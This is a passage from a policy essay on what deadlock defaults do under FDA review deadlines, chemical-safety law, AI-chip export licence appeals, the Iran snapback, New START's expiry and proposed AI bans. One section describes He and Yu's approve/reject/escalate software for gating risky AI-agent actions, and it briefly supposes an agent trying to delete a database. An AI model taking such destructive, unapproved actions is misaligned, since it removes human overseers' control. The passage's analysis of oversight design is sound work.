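The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such safety problems, so the data are compatible with either a small increase in withdrawals or an enormous one. The third measure is also ambiguous, since companies drop a tablet size for commercial reasons as well as for safety.

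Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, all FDA staff, challenged the data in a letter to the same journal, *The New England Journal of Medicine*. They disputed how the study had classified some of the drugs and argued that the agency's records did not support the study's conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and replied that the main association remained. The dispute shows that reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the estimates substantially.

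Difficult applications might both take longer to review and cause more trouble later, which would explain part of the pattern without any rushing. But that would also predict trouble among drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which were in the comparison group. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) used richer data and again found approvals piling up before deadlines and more safety problems among those drugs. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines were cutting short the last stage of deliberation.

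Faster review also saved lives. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee programme saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost no more than about 56,000. On these figures the programme did far more good than harm, even if some decisions were rushed. But the estimate covers the fees and the deadlines together, whereas the SANDBOX Act would impose a deadline without the fees. Much of the gain may have come from hiring more reviewers.

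The two laws also give a hurried reviewer different incentives. An FDA official who is still unsure on the last day can send the company a letter asking for more evidence, and the drug stays off the market. Under S. 2750, an unsure official who does nothing loses the decision to OSTP, and one who refuses must write a full justification, and OSTP can still overrule the refusal. If reviewers made worse decisions under the FDA's deadlines, they would probably do so under S. 2750's too, and some applications would get no review at all.

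### How the chemicals law reversed its default

The closest American precedent for presumed consent is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days. If the agency took no action in that time, the company could start production.

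The law did not require companies to test a substance before notifying the EPA. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety test data. To restrict a substance, the EPA had to show that it might pose an unreasonable risk, often without data and before the deadline. A company could therefore benefit from not testing. The EPA relied heavily on models that predicted a substance's toxicity from its resemblance to known ones.

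By 2005 the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new substances that companies had submitted, or about 11 percent. It also persuaded many companies to suspend the 90-day review period during talks, since a company that refused might receive an order restricting its product. When the EPA stayed silent and production began, reviewers might have found no cause for concern, or they might not have looked at all. Without a written finding, outsiders could not tell which. The EPA has said it made formal safety determinations on only about a fifth of new substances under the old law.

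Congress reversed the default in June 2016 with the bipartisan Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act. A company can now begin production only after the EPA has made a finding on the substance. If it finds that the substance is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If the EPA lacks enough information to judge, or thinks the substance may pose such a risk, it must issue an order with suitable restrictions. Missing data, which used to favour the company, now count against it. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still finish the review.

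Restrictions became much more common after the reform, partly because the law now required them whenever information was insufficient. The queue also grew, and by early 2017 more than 600 substances were awaiting a decision, about twice the usual number. In August, the EPA announced it had cleared the backlog, but it continued to miss its deadlines. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the GAO found that between 2017 and 2022 the EPA had typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days, partly because of poor workforce planning.

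These delays hurt manufacturers and some of the public. A new substance may be safer than the one it would replace, in which case each month of delay keeps the more dangerous product in use. Delaying an AI system that reads scans more accurately than current software would cause the same problem. Refunding the fee does little to make up for a company's lost sales and doesn't help patients.

The new default also shifted the dispute to what counted as a positive finding. During the first Trump administration, the EPA cleared some substances by considering mainly the uses a company intended and addressing other foreseeable uses through separate rules. Environmental groups objected that this avoided the restrictions Congress had required. The EPA abandoned the practice in 2021. A regulator can thus let more products through under either default, but since 2016 the EPA has had to issue a finding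 that others can challenge.

The GAO's figures also suggest how the SANDBOX Act might affect an overstretched agency. If reviewers finished fewer than one in ten applications within 90 days, OSTP could presume consent to the rest. Agencies would probably adapt as the EPA did under its old law, by sorting applications quickly and concentrating on the few that looked worst. That would work reasonably well for chemicals that resemble known ones, but less reliably for AI systems, whose dangers may not show in a written description and may take more than 90 days to find by testing.

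## Export licences for AI chips: sending a dispute up to an arbiter

The SANDBOX Act would let one White House office settle disputes over AI waivers, while the US government already sends disputes over AI chip exports through a series of arbiters. A company needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China, and each licence loosens a restriction on AI hardware for a particular buyer. The departments that review applications often disagree, and a written procedure sets out who then decides and how long each step may take.

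### The ladder from reviewer to President

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences for AI chips. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any application. *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), an executive order, set up the present system for resolving disputes between the agencies, and BIS's *Part 750* contains the current rules.

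Suppose a company wants to sell AI chips to a data centre in Southeast Asia. Commerce favours the sale, but Defense fears the buyer will pass the chips to China's military. BIS registers the application on 1 March, and everyone takes as long as the rules allow.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | BIS sends the application to the other departments | 9 days | 10 March |
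| Recommendations | Each department recommends approval or denial | 30 days | 9 April |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides alone | 14 days | 23 April |
| Appeal | A Senate-confirmed official of the losing department | 5 days | 28 April |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries vote; majority wins | 11 days | 9 May |
| Appeal | The head of the losing department | 5 days | 14 May |
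| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries vote; majority wins | 11 days | 25 May |
| Appeal to the President | The head of the losing department | 5 days | 30 May |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President, who has no deadline. The 90-day count pauses while the company answers questions, and during some checks on the buyer and consultations with other governments.

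A department that misses its 30-day deadline, or recommends denial without giving reasons and citing a legal basis, "shall be deemed to have no objection" to BIS's final decision. A department that doesn't respond loses its say, as it would under the SANDBOX Act, but BIS still has to decide on the licence, and the chips can't be exported until it does.

The chair of the Operating Committee is a Commerce civil servant. Mi-Yong Kim, who held the post from 2015 to 2021, says in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that the chair hears the four departments and then rules like a neutral judge, applying the regulations to the facts. In 1996, Clinton made an exception for certain commercial satellites and jet-engine parts, giving those decisions to a majority of the committee, according to the text on GovInfo.

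Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each have one vote on the Advisory Committee, so they can tie. Kim writes that the chair's decision then stands. In the example, if the chair approves the sale and Defense appeals, Defense needs three votes to stop it, so it must persuade both State and Energy if Commerce still supports the sale. If the chair had refused the licence, Commerce would have needed three votes to overturn the refusal.

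Each appeal also needs a more senior official to sign it, which discourages departments from fighting over minor cases. Kim says that about 1 percent of applications traditionally reached the Operating Committee, and 5 to 10 percent of its decisions went to the Advisory Committee. At those rates, about 300 of the 30,500 applications BIS processed in 2025 would have reached the Operating Committee, and 15 to 30 would have reached the Advisory Committee. The Review Board rarely hears a case.

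### How the H20 and H200 decisions were made

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. In April 2025, the government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The administration changed its mind that summer, but the licences were held up in what officials called the worst backlog in over 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. In August, Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for the licences. He had negotiated the terms with the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, although the ladder doesn't give a President the role of negotiator.

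The H200 is considerably more powerful. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on his social media site that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The announcement followed months of debate inside the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Commerce sent the licence applications to the other three departments only after the announcement. An official said their review was "not some perfunctory box we are checking", according to *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*, a Reuters story published in The Standard.

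The review did have some effect. In early February, Commerce had finished its analysis but the State Department was pressing for tougher conditions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, citing the *Financial Times*. Chinese customers held back their orders until they knew the terms. On 25 February, Nvidia said it had a licence to export small amounts of the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May, Commerce had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

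Trump therefore decided the main question, whether China could have the H200 at all, before the departments reviewed the applications. The departments could then argue only about buyers, quantities and conditions. Interagency discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether State's objections reached the Operating Committee or whether officials settled them informally.

Trump had the authority to do this, since the final appeal would have gone to him anyway. When a dispute goes through the appeals process, the President hears from a department head who has lost several times and has had to cite a legal basis for each appeal. But if the President announces his decision first, a department that objects has to ask him to reverse himself publicly.

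US approval still wasn't enough, because China could also block the sales. It restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the Trump administration had tightened its scrutiny of chip exports the day before.

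### What case-by-case review did to the departments' leverage

Five weeks after Trump's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its written policy to match. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a *presumption of denial*, so applicants had to show why they deserved an exception. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed.

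This change weakened the position of any department that wanted to refuse a licence. Defense could previously cite the presumption of denial itself as grounds, but now it needs an objection to the particular sale. The change also altered the ruling that everyone expected if talks failed, because the Operating Committee's chair is supposed to apply the written policy.

Suppose that a refusal is worth 100 to Defense, a licence with strict conditions is worth 60, and an unconditional licence is worth nothing. If the presumption gives Defense an 80 percent chance of persuading the chair to refuse, and it expects an unconditional licence if it loses, taking the dispute to the chair is worth 80, so Defense turns down a licence with strict conditions. If case-by-case review cuts its chance to 40 percent, going to the chair is worth only 40, and Defense accepts the compromise. State's reported push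 for tougher conditions rather than a refusal fits this pattern, though Trump's announcement could explain it just as well.

The new policy also gave reviewers something to work with. Exporters must certify, among other things, that:

- shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the sales won't delay orders from customers in the United States;
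- the buyer will screen remote users, so that banned companies can't rent the chips over the internet;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

Without the certification, the presumption of denial still applies, so a department can oppose a weak application by disputing what the exporter has certified. But the first two conditions mainly protect the American chip supply, and would be of little use to an official worried about what China's military might do with the H200.

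BIS can also avoid escalation by dropping the licence requirement for some exports, which leaves the other departments with no application to contest. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, complained that a change in the status of the United Arab Emirates had given G42, an Emirati AI company, access to advanced chips without a licence.

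BIS can also impose restrictions alone. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. BIS partly lifted the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that such letters don't need approval from State, Defense and Energy. This lets Commerce stop something dangerous quickly, but it also lets Commerce alone set the restrictions from which a negotiation starts.

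### How an arbiter changes the bargaining

Negotiators may bargain differently from the start if they know an arbiter is available, even though people often propose arbitration as a neutral way to break a deadlock.

On the earlier scale of AI autonomy from 0 to 10, the safety body wants 3 and the developer wants 9. Suppose they expect an arbiter to split the difference between their last offers. If neither moves, the ruling is 6. If the safety body offers 5 instead, the ruling rises to 7. Each point either side concedes moves the ruling half a point in the other's favour, so both do better to keep their original positions. Labour economists call this the *chilling effect* of arbitration.

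*Final-offer arbitration* is meant to give each side a reason to make a moderate offer. The arbiter must choose one side's offer exactly as it stands, not a number in between. Suppose the developer asks for 7 and the arbiter privately favours 5.5. If the safety body asks for 3, it loses because the developer's offer is closer to 5.5, but if it asks for 4.5, its own offer is closer and wins.

How moderate the offers are depends on how well the two sides can predict the arbiter. Suppose the arbiter's preferred number is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6, and each side cares only about the average result. If the safety body offers 4, a developer that asks for *x* wins with probability 1 − (*x* − 4)/4. Its average gain above 4 is (*x* − 4) × [1 − (*x* − 4)/4], which is greatest when *x* = 6. By the same reasoning, the safety body's best reply to 6 is 4. The offers end up two points apart,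 the full width of the range. If the range were 3 to 8, they would end up five points apart. Final-offer arbitration therefore does least to bring the sides together when neither can predict how the arbiter will rule, and such uncertainty is likely with a new kind of AI system.

Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber and Spiegel (1992) tested these systems in the laboratory in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*. Pairs of people bargained repeatedly over money. If they failed to agree, they either lost all of it or went to a simulated arbitrator. The arbitrator's fair award came from the same distribution under conventional and final-offer arbitration, so differences in uncertainty wouldn't distort the comparison.

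In the experiment, disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator and disagreement meant losing everything. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, even though it is meant to reduce them. Under conventional arbitration, pairs settled more often when the awards were more variable, which suggests that they disliked the risk. However, the conventional arbitrator didn't split the difference between the offers, so the comparison doesn't show how well final-offer arbitration solves that problem.

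On this evidence, an arbiter makes disagreement easier and therefore more common. Yet traditionally only about one export application in a hundred reached the Operating Committee. Most applications are probably uncontroversial, and the departments deal with each other on thousands of cases, so they can learn how the chair rules. They also have less reason to take extreme positions if the arbiter follows written policy than if the arbiter chooses a midpoint between their positions.

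Disputes increased when the policy became harder to interpret. Kim says that new rules on Huawei and other Chinese companies brought the committees a "massive number" of cases around 2020. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024) reports that in January 2024 a BIS official blamed delays in chip licensing on more frequent disagreements over recent, complex chip rules. Two departments can each read an unclear rule in their own favour and both expect to win. Uncertainty encouraged settlement in the experiment, but the people there faced the same known odds.

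### Approve, reject or escalate in software

Some engineers want to build a similar procedure into the systems that AI agents use. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, describe software that decides whether an agent may take a risky step, such as shutting down a server. The agent has no standing permission to do it. Several evaluators, most of them automated, examine the same request, and each approves, rejects or abstains. A fixed rule turns their answers into one of three results:

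- **Reject** if an evaluator with a veto rejects the request, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit.
- **Approve** if neither of those things has happened and there are enough approvals.
- **Escalate** in every other case.

The prototype has seven evaluators. A high-risk step needs four approvals, from at least three kinds of evaluator. Suppose three rejections block the step and nobody has a veto. With four approvals, two rejections and an abstention, the step goes ahead if the approvals are varied enough. With three approvals, two rejections and two abstentions, the software escalates it.

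Under the export rules, a department that doesn't answer BIS drops out of the dispute, which makes approval easier. Here, an evaluator that abstains makes approval harder, because four approvals are still required.

In tests with 10,000 simulated requests, the software blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones and took an average of 58 milliseconds to decide. The timing comparison left out ordinary human approval because it takes minutes. He and Yu don't say how long a person has to answer an escalated request or what happens if no answer comes. Since nothing runs without approval, the step doesn't happen. That is safe if the agent is trying to delete a database, but it could allow a lot of damage if the agent is trying to shut down a server that an attacker is using. The design allows special approval rules for emergencies, but someone has to write them in advance.

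### When the arbiter doesn't answer

Export licensing has the same gap, and companies have been left waiting because of it. The rules require BIS to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but if it does neither, the company still has no licence. By its own terms, Clinton's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Warren's letter puts the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and cites reports that BIS was holding some applications indefinitely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters in early 2026 for its paper *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, most of them in the chip industry, and those with bad experiences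 may have been more likely to reply. Several respondents said that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage until its leadership settled on a policy.

The delays have several causes. Soon after Trump took office in 2025, BIS told its licensing officers to stop all processing, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A 43-day government shutdown followed that year. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, citing Bloomberg, reports that BIS has also lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that Kessler insists on examining almost every application himself.

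Whatever the cause, the rules give Commerce the power to stall. If State or Defense delays, it loses its say after 30 days. Commerce, however, handles the application from start to finish and chairs all three committees. When Commerce delays, the restriction stays in place without anyone having to defend it. Warren asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly. If they aren't, a department can't use them to force a decision.

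The rules for the government's trade blacklist handle stalled cases better. The End-User Review Committee, which includes several departments, decides which foreign companies go on the list. If it doesn't reach a majority decision by its deadline, the matter moves up a level, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Under the same rule, a stalled licence case would go past Kessler to the cabinet secretaries and then to the President, but it could still wait there indefinitely.

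## Iran sanctions and New START: restrictions that return and limits that expire

American departments that disagree over a chip licence can appeal to the president, but rival states have no shared authority to settle their disputes. If they agree to limit AI one day, each will probably have to consent before the limits change, and a deadlock will leave them with whatever default the agreement set. No AI agreement has tested such a default yet, but two nuclear agreements have. Under the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, a deadlock brought old restrictions back in September 2025. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, a deadlock let the limits expire in February 2026.

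### How the snapback turned the veto around

In July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution lifted the Council's earlier sanctions once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps. It also set out a snapback in case Iran broke the deal:

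1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". It doesn't need any other state's agreement.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The state that gave notice can stop the process during the 30 days by reporting that the problem is resolved.
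4. If the Council hasn't adopted the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Russia, for example, can normally block sanctions on a friendly government by itself. The snapback removed this power by changing the question the Council votes on.

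| Resolution before the Council | Members likely to veto it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Impose new sanctions on Iran | China, Russia | No sanctions |
| Keep the old sanctions lifted | France, United Kingdom, United States | Sanctions return |

Under the second row, Russia gains nothing by vetoing the resolution, because it wants the resolution to pass. A single Western veto restores the sanctions, even if the other 14 members want to keep them lifted.

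The state that gives notice also gains a proposal power close to that of an Oregon school superintendent, because it can set the terms for withdrawing the notice.

Under the same resolution, the veto had the opposite effect for some nuclear exports to Iran. A commission of the deal's parties reviewed each proposed export. If it recommended approval, the Council's approval was automatic unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting the recommendation within five working days. One permanent member could preserve the approval by vetoing that resolution. Whether a veto favours caution or permission therefore depends on which one needs the vote.

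### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, and Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) sent their foreign ministers' case to the Council in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. The deal allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. By May 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, including 408.6 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, which the ministers said had no credible civilian use. Iran had publicly stopped keeping parts of the deal in 2019, a year after the United States left it.

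China and Russia had a rival draft ready the same day, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). It would have extended the 2015 arrangements, due to end on 18 October, by six months. On 19 September, the Council voted first on the resolution that the snapback required, which would have kept the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. South Korea, which held the presidency, abstained.

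A week later the Council rejected the six-month extension by the same vote. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* gives several reasons. France said that Iran had not met even a minimal demand for openness about its enriched uranium. Slovenia wanted precise conditions attached to any extra time.

The resolution to keep the relief fell five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. But the outcome still depended on the design. If the Europeans had instead needed a resolution imposing new sanctions, and all nine members who voted against the relief had supported it, they would have had just enough votes. Russia or China could then have vetoed it, leaving Iran free of UN sanctions even though the 15 governments held the same views.

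The old sanctions returned at the end of 27 September. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and a demand that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment.

Russia's ambassador told the Council that there had been no snapback and would be none. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued on behalf of China, Iran and Russia that the Europeans had no standing to give notice because they had broken the deal themselves and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. On this view, Resolution 2231 and the UN's restrictions on Iran ended on 18 October.

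The three European governments replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (United Nations, 2025) that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and followed every later step. The resolution's wording favours them, because it only encourages the parties to use the deal's own procedures and requires only a notice from a party that believes the deal has been broken. The text is less clear on whether a party loses the right to give that notice by breaking the deal itself. The United States raised a similar question in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, when it claimed "a fixed right to initiate snapback" in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020). Almost every other member of the Council rejected that claim, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

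In 2025 most members accepted the notice, and the UN Secretariat put the old sanctions list back online. Resolution 2231 specified what would happen if the Council failed to agree about sanctions, but it provided no arbiter to rule on whether a notice was valid and no procedure for a disagreement over whether the countdown had started.

### Whether the October date hastened the decision

The power to restore the earlier sanctions would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. A snapback completed before then would prevent the resolution from ending. Because the process took 30 days, the last safe day to begin was 17 September.

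The resolution's approaching expiry very probably hastened the Europeans' decision. They had spent six years accusing Iran of breaking the deal but had not used the snapback, and they wrote in their notice that they were acting before the resolution's provisions ended. In July 2025 they had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Since they were willing to postpone it on those terms, they would presumably have waited longer if there had been no deadline.

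An expiry date on the snapback can give the Europeans a reason to restore sanctions sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restoring sanctions is worth 40 to them, a negotiated settlement is worth 100, and another year of talks has a 20 percent chance of producing one. If the snapback never expires, they should wait, because they can still restore sanctions if the talks fail, which makes a year of talks worth 52 on average. If the snapback expires during that year, failed talks leave them with nothing, so waiting is worth only 20 and they should restore sanctions now. The example leaves out any enrichment Iran might do during the year, which would make waiting less attractive in both cases.

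Iran had a reason to stall, because the UN sanctions would be gone for good if it could keep the Europeans talking until 18 October. On 9 September, 12 days after the notice, Iran signed an agreement on renewed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The notice may have prompted this concession, but the Europeans decided it was not enough.

Events in June also pushed the Europeans towards a decision. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month. The Europeans may have started 20 days before they had to because Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency in October. As president, Russia couldn't have stopped the sanctions from returning, because that didn't require a vote, but it could have added to the confusion over procedure.

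### Sanctions without monitors

The snapback restored the sanctions automatically, but the people who would monitor them still had to be appointed. A Security Council committee, which works by consensus, oversees the sanctions, and a panel of experts investigates breaches. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that China and Russia, which deny that the committee exists, rejected the candidates for the panel and blocked an update of the sanctions list. The committee still had no chair in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

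The panel also had a one-year mandate, while the sanctions had no end date. On 17 September 2026, the United States proposed renewing the mandate. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that eleven members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the proposal. The veto was enough to end the monitoring because the panel needed the Council's approval to continue. A veto had been useless against the sanctions a year earlier, since they would continue unless the Council acted.

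The United States had accused Russia of opposing the panel to hide its own dealings with Iran. It claims Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and it plans a monitoring group outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a group could publish its findings, but it would lack the Council's authority, and Russia would have little reason to cooperate.

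The dispute also held up unrelated Council business. The Council normally assigns committee leadership at the start of each year, but it still could not do so by August 2026, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). China and Russia could not keep Iran off the agenda, because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, but they could block decisions that required consensus.

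The sanctions' effect on Iran's nuclear programme is hard to determine. By late October 2026, the IAEA still couldn't verify the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). But the inspectors had left before the snapback began, and a new war between Iran, Israel and the United States started in February 2026. Whatever made the inspectors leave, or the war, could have kept them out even without sanctions.

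### New START's single extension

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning warheads ready for use on long-range missiles or assigned to heavy bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's bases and required regular exchanges of data. Its initial term was ten years, and the two governments could agree to extend it once, by up to five years.

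The limits narrowly survived the first deadline. Donald Trump's first administration held out for wider terms, including a freeze on all warheads. Joe Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to end and agreed with Russia to extend it for the full five years, without conditions. The extension took effect two days before the deadline, and neither government could use the extension clause again.

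From then on, keeping the limits legally binding after 5 February 2026 would take a new agreement, so either government could let them expire by doing nothing. A new treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which meant that 34 senators could block it by voting no.

Relations had deteriorated long before the second deadline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and then stopped sharing data, though it promised to stay within the numerical limits.

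On 22 September 2025, between the Council's two votes on Iran, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep Russia within New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but no agreement followed. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump called for a new and better one instead of an extension. The following week, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

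A promise of this kind can restrain both sides for a while, since neither wants to pay for an arms race that the other might win. But it is weaker than the treaty because either government can drop it overnight, without the three months' notice that withdrawal from New START required, and neither can properly check whether the other is keeping it. Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries, which is what the inspections were for. Both countries keep warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles.

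### What a sunset clause should end

The effect of a deadlock depends on whether a sunset clause ends a permission or a restriction, which people often don't specify when they call such a clause a safeguard. If a permission expires, those who want to keep it must win agreement in time, and the restriction stays in force if they fail. But when the restriction itself is due to expire, its defenders are the ones who need agreement, and a deadlock lets it lapse.

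| What ends | What a deadlock produces | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from sanctions, 30 days after a notice | The sanctions return | Whoever wants sanctions |
| Resolution 2231, on 18 October 2025, if nobody gives notice | The UN restrictions end for good | Iran |
| New START's limits, on 5 February 2026 | The limits end | Whoever wants more deployed warheads |

The Iran resolution contained both kinds of expiry. Its strictest default could bring sanctions back, but that default was itself due to expire. The Europeans had to use it before then, and would have lost it if they had kept talking for another month.

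Suppose two governments cap the computing power of AI training runs. If they allow larger runs for one year, a government that wants to continue them after that has to persuade the other to renew the permission, but if the cap itself expires after a year, that government only has to prolong the talks. Both clauses could be titled "sunset" and have the same end date. The draft superintelligence treaty keeps its ban until a vote lifts it, while some chip designs would rely on rules that are replaced by stricter ones when they expire.

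An expiring permission also has a drawback. If the restriction that would return is very harsh, the parties may renew the permission without looking closely. The Iran snapback was also less automatic than a permission that expires on a set date, because someone first had to complain. During six years of violations, no complaint brought the sanctions back.

The comparison with AI is weakest on reversibility. A government can freeze a bank account again, stop the next arms shipment, or take warheads off missiles if it later agrees to. Even so, the snapback restricted future trade but left Iran with the uranium it had enriched in the meantime and what its engineers had learned from enriching it.

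With AI, how much the difference matters depends on what the permission allowed. If it let an agent use the internet or a customer use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access the day the permission ends. If it allowed a large training run, its expiry can prevent the next run, but the trained model still exists. If it allowed the release of a model's weights, the developer can't take back the copies others have already downloaded.

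## Proposed AI bans that stay until a vote lifts them

New START's limits expired because keeping them required a new agreement. By contrast, three proposed AI bans would have no end date, so anyone who wanted to loosen them would have to win agreement first. One covers the US government's own use of AI, and another caps the training of new models worldwide. The third is a petition to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. None is law yet, so for now opponents only have to block the first vote.

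### Congress approving one system at a time

After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, O'Keefe (2026) proposed in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress approve the government's riskiest AI systems individually. Soldiers and civil servants may resist an illegal order, partly because they could go to prison for obeying it, but an AI system that did the work of a whole department might obey every order. The Senate already confirms department heads, and O'Keefe argues that the design of such a system would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

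Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", areas in which the executive branch could not use AI without permission. O'Keefe's suggestions include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. His example is a system that searches camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications for signs of crime. A president could use it to investigate political opponents while ignoring allies. Many agencies do no work in these areas and would be exempt.

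Within the protected areas, Congress would approve narrow AI systems in advance, which O'Keefe thinks are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. It would also approve testing and development in advance, because an agency can't propose a system in any detail until it has built and tested one.

For anything else, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, and who may use it and for what purposes. Congress would negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law exempting only that system. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

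In risky cases, Congress could add a sunset clause to its approval. O'Keefe treats this as optional, but it would make a large difference, because without it the system would stay in use until Congress passed another law to stop it. The president could veto that law, and 34 senators could then block an override. With a two-year sunset, the president would have to win a new vote to keep the system.

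Congress would have a strong bargaining position before the first approval, because it writes the final bill and the ban would stay in place if the president vetoed that bill. However, the ban would be an ordinary law, so repealing all of it would take the same vote as exempting one system. A president whose party controlled Congress might ask for repeal instead of an exemption.

### O'Keefe's answer on gridlock

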